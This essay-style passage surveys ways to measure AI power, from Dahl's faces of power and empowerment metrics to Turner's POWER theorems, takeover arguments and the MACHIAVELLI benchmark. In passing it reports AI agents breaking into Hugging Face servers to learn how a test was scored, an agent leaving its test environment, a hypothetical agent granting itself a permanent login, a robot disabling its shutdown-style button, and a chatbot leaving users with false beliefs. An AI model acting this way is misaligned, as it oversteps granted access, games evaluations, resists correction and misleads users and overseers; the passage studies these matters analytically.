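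The majority also raised the possibility that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. The model would hold the power in that case, because nobody at Anthropic would have to act at the time. A milder problem occurred in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix it. The military used a different version with fewer restrictions, so the incident is little evidence of how often that version would refuse.

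The Pentagon mainly feared the power of Claude's developer rather than of Claude itself. It was willing to replace Claude with other models that were just as opaque and might also refuse or fail. Those models differed mainly in who trained them and what terms the developer accepted. If the department had mainly feared opaque models, it would have needed more testing or less AI, and changing suppliers would not have helped much.

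Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it, because the full court has reversed several such rulings since 2018.

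The ruling may matter more to other companies than to Anthropic. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same designation. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a brief in which seventeen former officials from both parties similarly argue that the ruling threatens all defense contractors. If Henderson and the officials are right, the designation increased the Pentagon's power over other contractors even though it did not change Anthropic's position. A profile needs a separate entry for those contractors, and the evidence would be contract terms that they accept without objecting.

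### Agendas, beliefs and structures

Critics of Dahl have long argued that his approach misses that last kind of power. In 1962, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that Dahl's study of New Haven looked at who won decisions but overlooked who kept proposals from coming up. In 1974, the social theorist Steven Lukes added that people may comply without complaint because someone has shaped what they believe and want. These two forms of power became known as the second and third "faces" of power.

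Guzzini (1993), in *Structural power*, finds three different ideas in what scholars of world politics call structural power. The first is indirect power through institutions, as when a state gets the rules of a trade body written in its favor. The second is power that nobody intends, such as the effect of one country's interest rates on its neighbors. The third is impersonal power, which does not belong to any particular actor. Guzzini proposes that analysts pair the power of agents with a separate concept, impersonal governance, rather than stretch the word "power" to cover all three.

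Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, replies that the critics attacked one of Dahl's measures rather than his concept. Dahl's New Haven study used six measures of influence, and Bachrach and Baratz addressed only the one that counted successful proposals and vetoes. Dahl's concept of power is getting others to do what they would not otherwise have done, which includes keeping an item off an agenda or changing what voters want. Lukes later conceded that Dahl's 1957 concept covers all three faces, although he considered it too broad to guide research. Baldwin also points out that Dahl once worked out how to derive some 14,000 types of influence, which is hard to reconcile with calling his view "one-dimensional".

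The reply works for agendas. Suppose a city council uses an AI system to sort residents' proposals and pick twenty for discussion. The target is the council, the issue is which proposals it discusses, and the baseline is a clerk's selection. The council could have both the clerk and the system sort the same proposals and compare the selections. An entry for the system's power over the final votes would not show its influence on the agenda, because the councilors might vote exactly as they liked on the twenty proposals they saw.

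This approach also works for beliefs, but they are harder to measure. The Claude.ai users who adopted false beliefs and rated the conversations well are the sort of people Lukes had in mind. They had no complaint, so an assessor who waited for users to object would miss them. A randomized experiment could still reveal a change in their beliefs, as the persuasion studies do, because it doesn't need the participants to notice.

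Baldwin is less convincing on unintended power. He reads Dahl's phrase "get B to do something" as implying a purpose, so his concept of power would exclude many of the effects that interest Guzzini. A profile doesn't need this restriction, since M doesn't depend on intentions. If an AI system makes students' essays more alike, its profile would include that effect even if no one intended it.

Baldwin has a stronger point about trade-offs. Lukes discussed a study of Gary, Indiana, where steelworkers put up with dangerously polluted air, and he assumed that cleaner air would not have threatened their jobs. Baldwin replies that this assumption is crucial, because if jobs were at stake, the workers may have made a painful choice that they understood. Similarly, a user who lets a chatbot write all her emails may have decided that she prefers the free time to the practice. An assessor shouldn't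 assume that somebody has shaped her wants just because she depends on the system.

Impersonal power is the hardest kind to fit into a profile, because there is nobody to name in the holder field. For example, the Pentagon's security rules made it more dependent on Anthropic, though nobody wrote them to help the company. Anthropic's clearance for classified work took 18 months of vetting, and rivals had to pass their own checks before they could replace it. The circumstances field can record such rules, which would follow Guzzini's advice to describe impersonal rules alongside agents.

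Describing power by target and issue won't work if the pattern appears only across many entries. If a thousand banks each use an AI model to assess loans and can easily switch to any of five suppliers, no supplier has much power over any bank. But if all five models were trained on similar data, the banks may turn down the same applicants, who then can't borrow from any of them. Each bank's entry would correctly show low dependence, and an assessor would discover the problem only by comparing the banks' decisions.

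## Empowerment as one number, and split by person and issue

Empowerment is a single number that measures how much an agent can affect what happens next. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed it in 2005, and one of its uses is to guide agents that have no particular goal yet. For example, a goalkeeper who doesn't know where a penalty will go stands in the middle of the goal, where he has more empowerment than beside a post because he can reach more places.

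The calculation uses mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one thing from another. Suppose a system sends a lamp one of two commands, "on" or "off", with equal probability, and an observer sees only the lamp. If the lamp always matches the command, the observer can work out the command every time and gains 1 bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If the commands have no effect on the lamp, the observer gains 0 bits. If the lamp matches the command nine times out of ten, the observer gains about 0.53 bits.

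Write A for the agent's action and S′ for the state of its surroundings afterward. The mutual information between them is

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is the sum of each outcome's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. H(S′) is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who doesn't know the action, and H(S′ | A) is the average uncertainty left once they do. For the lamp that responds correctly nine times out of ten, these are 1 bit and about 0.47 bits.

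Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. A system that only ever sends "on" gets 0 bits, although it could have turned the lamp off. Empowerment therefore uses whichever mix of actions gives the highest figure:

empowerment = maximum over p(a) of I(A; S′)

where p(a) is the probability of each action. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a communication channel. If a panel has two buttons that turn a lamp on and one that turns it off, pressing all three equally often gives 0.92 bits, but pressing the "off" button half the time gives the full 1 bit.

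*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of outcomes an agent can bring about. An agent with 3 bits of empowerment can choose among eight outcomes. In the paper's example, a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares looked three moves ahead, and its empowerment ranged from the equivalent of about 5 outcomes to about 16. Empowerment was generally low in the corners, where the taxi had few places to go, and higher near a waiting passenger, whom the taxi could pick up.

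### Two lamps, or a lamp and a loan

Suppose one AI system controls two lamps, and another controls one lamp and whether a bank approves a loan. Each can bring about four outcomes, so each has 2 bits of empowerment. Only the second system has power over anybody, but its score would stay the same if it controlled a second lamp instead of the loan decision. Empowerment depends on how many outcomes the agent can tell apart and choose among, not on whom they affect.

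The score also depends on how finely the modeler describes each outcome. A dimmer with 16 distinguishable settings scores 4 bits, four times as much as the loan decision. Jung and colleagues had a related problem with simulated machines whose positions vary continuously. If every action leads to a slightly different position, the score is always at its maximum, so they added a little random noise to blur the smallest differences.

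The 2005 definition counts only the effects that the agent's own sensors can register. If a chatbot persuades a woman to vote and never hears from her again, her vote would not count toward its empowerment. An assessor can include votes in S′, but then needs data on how people voted.

### Estimating empowerment from an agent's records

An AI agent that browses the web can reach far too many pages for anyone to list every outcome. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, offer a way around this with an algorithm called EELMA. It estimates *effective* empowerment, which is based on the actions the agent actually takes instead of the best possible mix. The algorithm has four steps:

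1. Record what the agent observes and does, as text. Pair each step with an observation from later in the same run, a random number of steps ahead.
2. Use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar numbers.
3. Train a network to pick out the true later observation from among observations taken from other runs. Do this twice, once using only the current observation and once using the agent's action as well.
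4. Subtract the first set of scores from the second and take the average.

The result estimates how much knowing the action improves a prediction of what comes later:

average of log [ P(later observation | current observation, action) / P(later observation | current observation) ]

Song and colleagues tested their algorithm, EELMA, on text versions of two small games for which they could calculate the true values. In one, the agent moves around a grid with boxes. The other is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. The rank correlation between estimated and true values across game positions was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The older method treats each new sentence as a new situation, so rewording the descriptions made it much less accurate. Its typical error in the grid game was 0.30 bits, against 0.05 for EELMA.

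An agent's effective empowerment can be far below the maximum a perfect player could achieve. As the researchers added boxes or disks, it fell relative to that maximum, and the agents' success fell too. When the researchers stopped telling the agent to reason step by step in the grid game, its effective empowerment dropped from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. A score therefore applies to a model with particular instructions, and an assessor should record those instructions with it.

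The researchers also hoped that empowerment could serve as a measure of skill, so that they wouldn't have to design tasks. They tested four models on WebArena, a set of imitation websites. On three of the four kinds of site, the correlation between empowerment and task performance was 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, and the correlation across all sites and models was only 0.39. On a customer-service test called τ-bench, larger models had higher empowerment scores and did better in the airline tasks, but the order reversed in the retail tasks. The overall correlation on τ-bench was 0.71, based on only six data points.

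The exceptions show that the number reflects more than skill. The retail tasks were so hard that the models passed only 3% to 7% of them. The smaller models invented many invalid commands and got varied error messages back, which raised their empowerment scores. On the imitation Reddit site, a model called Qwen left for outside websites, mostly the real Reddit, in about 40% of its runs. It had a fairly high empowerment score but did badly at its tasks. An assessor worried about power would want to know that an agent had left its test environment, but the score is a poor way to detect this because error messages also raise it.

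The estimates also depend on the performance measure, which gave more credit for finishing quickly. OpenAI's o3 completed 99 tasks across the four sites and its GPT-4o completed 92, but GPT-4o was usually faster and had higher estimated empowerment on every site. Someone who cares mainly about whether an agent eventually succeeds might rank o3 higher.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect empowerment to track performance. Their argument assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all possible states, which would make the state of a lamp as likely to matter as the state of a loan.

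In one test of EELMA, the agent had to find a username and password on a separate page before it could manage an online shop. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative score reflects estimation error. The gap still suggests that EELMA could flag moments when an agent gains access, even if nobody thought to look for them. But a shopkeeper's authorized assistant and a thief would get the same score for the same login. A person would still have to find out whose shop it was and what the agent could now do to its customers.

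The researchers acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture indirect influence on others' beliefs and decisions. The definition of mutual information allows for such influence, since S′ could include what a person believes. But their data consisted of games, web pages and responses from simulated services, which leave out most of what a persuasive chatbot changes.

### Bits compared with changes in the odds

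Bits and Dahl's M, the change in the probability of a response, can describe the same relationship quite differently. Suppose A either acts or does nothing, with equal probability, and B either responds or doesn't:

| Chance of response if A acts | Chance if A does nothing | M | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.091 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.066 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.029 |
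| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.052 |

The first row has the same odds as Dahl's example of a president who appeals on television for a tax increase. Someone who doesn't know whether he made the appeal should put the chance of an increase at 0.25, which corresponds to 0.811 bits of uncertainty. Knowing whether he made it reduces the average uncertainty by 0.091 bits, to 0.720.

The second row swaps the odds, so the appeal now backfires. M changes sign, but the number of bits stays the same because the Senate's decision is just as informative about what the president did. Dahl's request that his son mow the lawn, which had an M of −1, scores a full bit. That score fairly describes what a father could achieve if he knew his son would do the opposite of what he asked, but it is misleading about what he achieves by asking.

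The third row has the same M as the first but fewer bits. A response that rarely happens without A is better evidence that A acted, so an increase from 0.1 to 0.4 carries more information than one from 0.35 to 0.65. As a result, M and bits can rank two cases in opposite orders. The fourth row has twice the M of the fifth but only a little over half the bits. A campaign would prefer the fourth case, because contacting 1,000 people would gain it 200 votes there and 100 in the fifth.

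Using the best mix of actions instead of making every action equally likely would raise these figures by at most 0.003 bits. The figures would still leave out the direction, and the fourth and fifth rows would keep the same order.

Bits have an advantage when there are many possible responses. If an assistant can reliably steer a user to any of eight products, its power over her choice is 3 bits. To use M, an assessor would have to pick a product first or calculate M for each one. Bits are therefore better suited to an initial search for influence, including kinds that nobody expected. Once the search finds some, an entry needs M to show the direction of the influence and how many people it would move.

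### What a total can show about one issue

A total score does limit what an agent can do on any single issue. Let Y be the part of S′ that concerns one issue, such as whether the bank approves the loan. Anyone who knows S′ can work out Y, so Y can't reveal more about the agent's action than S′ does:

I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; S′)

This is a case of the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. The inequality still holds if each side of it is calculated with its own best mix of actions, so an agent's empowerment on one issue can't exceed its total. If the system with the lamp and the loan had a total of 0 bits, an assessor would know that it had no power over the loan.

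The total has to be very low to be reassuring. The second study of the petition chatbots found an effect of 19.7 percentage points. With two equally likely actions and a yes-or-no response, an effect that large requires at least 0.028 bits, so a total of 0.03 bits wouldn't rule it out for one listener.

A high total doesn't show which issues a system has power over. Suppose a chatbot talks separately to a million people who don't influence each other, and has 0.028 bits of power over whether each one signs. Its total is 28,000 bits, the same as that of a control panel with 28,000 working light switches.

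Even the full set of entries may not add up to the total. If one switch controls two lamps together, each lamp's entry is 1 bit, but the total is also 1 bit, not 2. The total can also be larger than the sum of the entries. Suppose a system decides whether two lamps match, but which lamps are on is otherwise random. Either lamp alone reveals nothing about the system's choice, so each entry is 0 bits, but the two together reveal it, so the total is 1 bit. An AI system could likewise make two banks agree about an applicant without making either more likely to lend. This influence would be included in a total covering both banks but not in the separate entries for each bank.

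The inequality is a theorem, but using it to limit a real system's power requires four assumptions:

- The description of S′ includes everything needed to work out Y. A model of a website that leaves out its visitors puts no limit on power over them.
- Both figures use the same starting point, actions and period. A limit on what an agent can do in three moves doesn't apply to what it can do in a thousand.
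- The modeler has the right probabilities for what follows each action. People who learn to resist a chatbot, or to trust it, change those probabilities.
- The total is a true maximum, or at least not an underestimate. EELMA's estimates don't meet this condition, because they cover only what the agent happened to do and contain errors of their own.

These conditions are realistic in a small game. For a chatbot with millions of users, calculating a trustworthy total would probably be harder than measuring the few entries that matter for a decision, so the limit has little practical use there.

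### What happens to a bystander

The calculation works just as well when the agent is a person, so an assessor can ask how an AI system changes what that person can do. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) applies it to bystanders, people who share a space with an AI assistant that works for someone else. In one example, an AI keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for her colleagues to arrange their own work.

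They define disempowerment as a difference:

disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

Each term adds up the bystander's effective empowerment over a whole episode, counting later moments slightly less. The reference corresponds to the baseline in a power profile. In the experiments, the reference was an assistant that acted at random.

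The experiments took place on simulated grids of 25 squares. A user and a bystander each tried to reach their own goals, and boxes could block their way. The researchers trained the assistant either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They also gave it four levels of ability, with 100 randomly generated layouts for each. This is how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under the random assistant:

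| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More ability didn't always mean more harm to the bystander. The differences between the two objectives could easily be due to chance at the first two levels of ability, but the objective clearly mattered at the other two. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant that inferred goals treated the bystander's movements as a nuisance and froze her to stop them. The other assistant's calculations already assumed that she would move at random, so it had less reason to interfere.

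The layouts came from a program that started each user where boxes could trap them and tried to leave the bystander's route clear. Layouts from another program might have produced very different rates, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often real assistants would harm bystanders.

The choice of reference also affects the results. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner by a box that the assistant never moved. She counts as disempowered, even though the assistant did nothing to her, because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident. Compared with having no assistant, she would have lost nothing. In the last row of the table, the random assistant could presumably freeze her too, which would lower the standard that the trained assistant had to meet.

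A theorem in the paper gives a condition under which a bystander must lose overall. Suppose an assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander more often than the reference does. If there are at least η extra actions of this kind, each costs the bystander at least δ, and her gains from everything else are at most ε, then she is worse off whenever

η × δ > ε

For example, ten extra actions that each reduce her empowerment by 0.2 bits outweigh gains of 1.5 bits. The arithmetic is simple, but the three numbers are hard to find. Still, it shows that harmful options lead to a net loss only if the assistant keeps choosing them.

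Adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective raised her empowerment in 52% of a further 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered her, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. The researchers weighted the two people equally and acknowledge that no weighting is obviously correct.

The measurement is narrower than the word "disempowerment" suggests. The program had the bystander make each possible move, let everyone move at random for the rest of a three-step period, and recorded where she ended up. So the issue in the corresponding entry is where she can go within three steps. An assistant could leave that unchanged while taking away something she cared about more.

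### Counting each person's power before adding it up

In the work of Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, an AI system has the task of preserving human power, so it needs a measure of how much power each person has. Their measure starts from goals instead of information. For each person and each goal that the person might have, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, estimate the probability that the person would achieve the goal if she pursued it. The estimate allows for human mistakes and for what other people and the AI would do. Her power in bits is then

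power = log₂ (sum over goals of Cᶻ)

where C is that probability and z is a number greater than 1, usually 2. A person who can be sure of achieving any one of four goals has 2 bits, the same as her empowerment.

The exponent gives more weight to reliable choices. Suppose a woman can choose between two jobs and be sure of getting the one she picks. Her power is log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. Now suppose she can choose between two recruitment agencies, each of which would place her at random in one of two jobs. There are four possible jobs, and she has a 50% chance of getting whichever one she wants. With z = 2, her power is log₂(4 × 0.5²), or 0 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because an observer could always tell from her job which option she had picked.

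A robot that maximized a person's empowerment would give her as many options as it could. Heitzig and Potham's measure also allows for the person's mistakes. A robot using it would stop adding options at some point, because a person with very many options is less likely to find the one she wants.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar formula from a list of requirements, with C now also falling the longer a goal takes. Only after working out each person's power do they combine the results:

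combined power = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−x × power))

where a larger x gives more protection to those with the least power. With x = 1, two people with 1 bit each have a combined power of 0. If one of them lost her last bit and the other rose to 10 bits, the combined figure would fall slightly below 0, so the AI would have no reason to make the change. A plain sum would rise from 2 bits to 10.

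That protection weakens as the population grows. With three people at 1 bit each and x = 1, taking away one person's only choice raises the combined figure if the other two rise above 2 bits each. x would have to be about 20 to ensure that gains to a million other people could never outweigh such a loss. Heitzig and Potham give the general condition and admit that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme.

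Before adding anything up, their method produces a value of C for every person and every goal. This table of people and issues is the most useful part of the method for a power profile. If an assessor calculated the table once with the AI system and once with a baseline, and ignored the adjustment for delay, each difference between the two tables would be the change in the probability that one person achieves one goal, which is M with that person's own success as the response.

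The later steps discard information that an assessor might want. The formula treats every goal alike, so the color of a lamp counts as much as a medical treatment if both are on the list. In an example from the 2026 paper, a robot decides whether to leave two buttons working, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. In most versions, the robot disables the second button, because pressing it would permanently deprive the person of the robot's help. Her overall score rises, but her power over whether the robot continues to exist, which a profile would list separately, falls to zero.

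There is still little evidence that the approach works in practice. In all five training runs in the 2025 paper, a robot on a small grid learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of a person's way without being told where the person wanted to go. There was only one person on the grid, so the experiment didn't test how the robot would divide power among several people.

### When an AI system's gain is someone's loss

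A measure of human power doesn't show how much power the AI system has. Heitzig and Potham point out that a robot could do research for people and publish everything it found, but understand more of the results than people did. People would gain power, but the robot would gain more. Whether that should worry anyone depends partly on whether one party can gain power only at another's expense.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales argues that people necessarily lose power when an AI system gains some kinds of power, but not when it gains others. He uses the distinction between power over someone and power to do something. If an AI system dominates people, meaning that it has illegitimate power over them, then they are disempowered by definition. But a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and so power to do things, while her patients gain power too. The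 usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power to do things, since money and technology help with almost any goal. Bales concludes that it takes a further argument to show that AI systems seeking this kind of power would disempower humans.

Suppose an AI system and a woman each control one lamp, so each has 1 bit of empowerment. If someone installs a third lamp and gives the system control of it, the system has 2 bits and she still has 1. If the system takes control of her lamp instead, it has 2 bits and she has none. The system's score is the same in both cases. Bales avoids calling power "zero-sum" partly because the term implies that gains and losses are amounts of the same thing. Even when both are measured in bits, they don't have to cancel out.

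Having power over someone doesn't always leave that person worse off. Bales borrows the example of an honorable basketball coach who decides how her players train, with their consent and for their benefit. A profile could record that the coach has a large effect on the odds without implying that the players were worse off. To find out whether they were, an assessor would need separate entries for what the players themselves can do.

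Bales describes two other kinds of loss. People are *incapacitated* if they lose the power to build good lives for themselves, and humanity is *disenfranchised* if it loses its influence over where civilization is heading. Either could happen without an AI system giving anyone an order, for example if it took land or energy that people needed. He thinks this is most likely if the system's goals are so broad that more resources would always help it achieve them, since a system with modest goals would probably need fewer resources.

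He also doubts that a system's power over people would keep growing with its abilities. A moderately capable system might have reason to control people because it needed their labor or because they could shut it down. A far more capable one might need nothing from people and face no threat from them, so it would have less reason to control them, although it could still use up what they depended on.

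Scarcity often determines whether one party's gain is another's loss. An AI assistant that learns to sort a manager's email gains power to do something without taking anything from her colleagues. If it learns to book meeting rooms the moment they become free, it leaves her colleagues with less access to rooms when the building has three, but hardly affects them when it has thirty and most are empty.

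## Measures of power-seeking

Suppose a company gives an AI agent administrator rights to its servers so that it can install updates. The agent now has power over who can log in, but it didn't seek that power. At another company, an agent starts with only the rights it needs, then acquires power by giving itself a permanent login that its task doesn't require. A third agent would do the same if its servers weren't locked down. It is disposed to seek power, even though it has little and its logs contain no attempts to gain more.

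An assessor needs different evidence to show that an AI system has power, has acquired it, or is disposed to seek it. The assessor can test what the system is able to do and search its logs for acquisitions. A disposition is harder to establish because it concerns what the system would do in situations that may not have come up. An acquisition can be misleading evidence of a disposition, since an agent that gained an extra login may have misread its instructions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained access to another company's servers, but mainly to find out how a test was scored.

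POWER, the best-known formal measure, quantifies how much power an agent has. Behavioral tests count how often a system gains power or tries to, and researchers use those counts to estimate its disposition to seek power.

### An average over possible goals

POWER is a measure of how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many goals it might have. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define it for a simplified world called a Markov decision process. This world is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent picks an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A goal takes the form of a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. The definition is

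POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

- s is the agent's current state.
- R(s) is the reward for being in that state.
- γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one.
- V*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from s onward if it played perfectly.
- E is the average over a range of reward functions, which the researcher chooses.

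Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't change. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, so the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

For example, suppose an agent can move in one step to any of n states, and will then stay there forever. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A perfect player picks the state with the highest reward, m, and collects γm + γ²m + γ³m and so on, which adds up to γm/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves m. POWER is therefore the average value of the highest of n random numbers. The chance that all n numbers fall below x is xⁿ, so that average is

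∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1)

| Lasting outcomes the agent can choose from | POWER |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

An agent with only one possible outcome, such as permanent shutdown, still scores 0.5, because it gets whatever reward that outcome carries. Going from one outcome to three adds 0.25, slightly more than going from three to 100. The scale therefore distinguishes agents with no choice from those with a few choices, but barely distinguishes between agents with many.

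### Goals, skill and other players

POWER depends heavily on which goals the researcher averages over. If all of those goals reward only shutdown, an agent has the highest possible POWER when it is shut down.

The measure also assumes perfect play. Turner and colleagues point out that it seems wrong to say you have the power to win the lottery just because some choice of ticket would make you rich. They offer a version based on the best strategies an agent knows. In one of their examples, an agent could reach five final outcomes, but reaching either of two of them requires finding a single action among an astronomical number. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random scores 0.5, one that has learned to reach the three easy outcomes scores 0.75, and a perfect player scores 0.83. An assessor of a real AI system would need this version, because no real system plays perfectly.

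The original definition of POWER covers a single agent and treats everyone else as part of its environment. A bank manager who might refuse the agent a loan is treated as part of the rules that determine the next state. POWER therefore doesn't specify a target. Like empowerment, it also doesn't distinguish between control over a loan and control over a lamp.

Jacob Stavrianos extended POWER to several players in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), a project that Turner supervised. Each player's POWER is the best result she could expect, averaged over her possible goals, given how the others play. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors, scoring 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If both always choose rock, either could win every round by switching to paper, so each has a POWER of 1. If both choose at random, neither can do better than break even on average, so each has a POWER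 of 0.

Stavrianos proves that in any game where the players' rewards add up to a fixed total, their combined POWER is at least that total. It equals the total only when no player could do better by changing strategy. When a player makes fewer mistakes, its opponents therefore have fewer opportunities to exploit. An AI system's POWER can fall as people learn to resist it, even if the system itself hasn't changed. But POWER combines the effects of all the other players, so it doesn't show which of them the system has power over.

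### Restricting the goals to one issue

A researcher can make POWER specific to an issue by averaging only over goals that concern that issue. Suppose one system controls a lamp and a loan, and another controls two lamps. Each can choose among four lasting outcomes, so each has a POWER of 0.8. If the researcher includes only goals that depend on the loan, the first system can choose between two relevant outcomes and scores 0.67. The second can't affect the loan, so it scores 0.5.

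For a yes-or-no decision, this restricted POWER is closely related to M, the change in the odds. Let a be the reward if the target says yes and b the reward if the target says no, both random numbers between 0 and 1. Acting and not acting lead to expected rewards that differ by M × (a − b). A perfect player chooses the better of the two, which beats their average by half the difference. Since two random numbers between 0 and 1 are 1/3 apart on average,

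POWER on one yes-or-no issue = 1/2 + |M|/6

The petition chatbots' effect of 19.7 percentage points gives a POWER of about 0.53. The formula ignores the sign of M, as a measurement in bits does.

An assessor who already knows M has no reason to convert it. Restricted POWER would be more useful for an issue with many possible outcomes or many steps, such as which supplier a hospital chooses after a year of negotiations. The assessor would still have to name the hospital as the target and model how it responds.

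### Do most goals favor power?

Turner and colleagues asked whether a capable agent would tend to seek power under most goals. There are infinitely many possible goals, so they had to define "most". They took any reward function, shuffled which states get which rewards, and counted how often seeking power was the best choice. Suppose an agent can choose shutdown or either of two other lasting outcomes, and the three are worth 3, 2 and 1 points in some order. Shutdown is the best choice in only two of the six possible orders, so staying on is best in most of them.

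Their theorems generalize this. If one set of options contains a copy of another set, then at least as many shuffles give more POWER to the larger set as give more to the smaller one. Under further conditions, choosing the larger set is also usually the best action. An agent that cares about its average reward over the long run therefore usually does best by avoiding shutdown, provided it has other lasting outcomes to choose from.

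Seeking POWER isn't always the best choice, even in this model. In one example, going north leads to three final outcomes, while going northeast leads to two of the same three. North has the higher POWER, 0.75 compared with 0.67. But northeast is the more direct route to its two outcomes, and one of them is the best of the three for about two-thirds of goals, so going north is a detour for most goals.

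The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that these theorems don't support the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. He distinguishes the claims that power would help with many goals and that many agents would pursue it from the much stronger claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent with high POWER might use it to save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

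Thorstad next objects that the theorems' results depend on how a modeler counts outcomes. Suppose a programmer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favor going there. In the worked example above, replacing one shutdown state with 100 Dreamland states would raise POWER from 0.5 to 0.99. If agents behaved this way, people could make them safe by offering them Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would treat all the Dreamland states as much the same, counting states is a poor guide to whether it would accept shutdown.

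He also doubts that shuffled goals show anything about the goals an agent is likely to have. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most shuffles of those preferences would favor a crime, but that doesn't mean he avoids crime by luck. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he similarly objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, who will at least try to give them good goals.

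The main reply is *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025). Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer a position that keeps all the options of another and adds new ones. Unlike Turner and colleagues, Tarsney doesn't assume rewards at every step. Tarsney also explains that default tendencies matter even though designers will try to change them, because if most goals favor seeking power, developers can't be extremely confident that they have trained the tendency out of a system before they release it.

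This answers part of Thorstad's complaint about designers, but it doesn't show how likely the training is to fail, and Tarsney is unsure how hard alignment will be. The result is also hard to use for prediction, because real choices usually close off some options while opening others. Tarsney thinks it is more useful for agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) avoids averaging over goals by treating people's ability to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent, whatever its goals. This gives the direction of the agent's incentive but not its size. By the paper's own account, this is not enough to predict what an agent will do.

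Turner has since rejected an assumption behind this line of work, that reward functions are goals. He calls this a misconception in a note on his website's copy of Stavrianos's post. Rewards in training shape a model's behavior, but the model doesn't necessarily end up pursuing reward.

Thorstad is right that the theorems can't supply a probability for any particular model, but his evidence that language models would behave better is also thin. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it will do when it has tools and a difficult task, so researchers have to observe how it acts in that situation.

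### What models do when nobody asks them to seek power

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark from 2023, was an early attempt to measure power-seeking with text adventure games. A model chooses what to do in each scene and tries to unlock achievements. A language model labeled the scenes to record the effects of these choices, and its labels were checked against human labels. The benchmark scores gains in power, including economic, physical and social power, as well as harm to other characters and violations such as stealing and spying. Scores are scaled so that a player who chooses at random gets 100, which helps separate the effects of a model's choices from power that any player would gain through the plot.

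*porting machiavelli to inspect* (2026) reports results from a version of the benchmark that a developer rebuilt for a newer testing system. Recent Claude models often did no better than random choice on the ethical measures, and sometimes did worse. But no model played a game more than once, and one didn't finish the set. The models also saw only the current scene, not earlier ones, so the games are a poor test of long-term plans to gain power.

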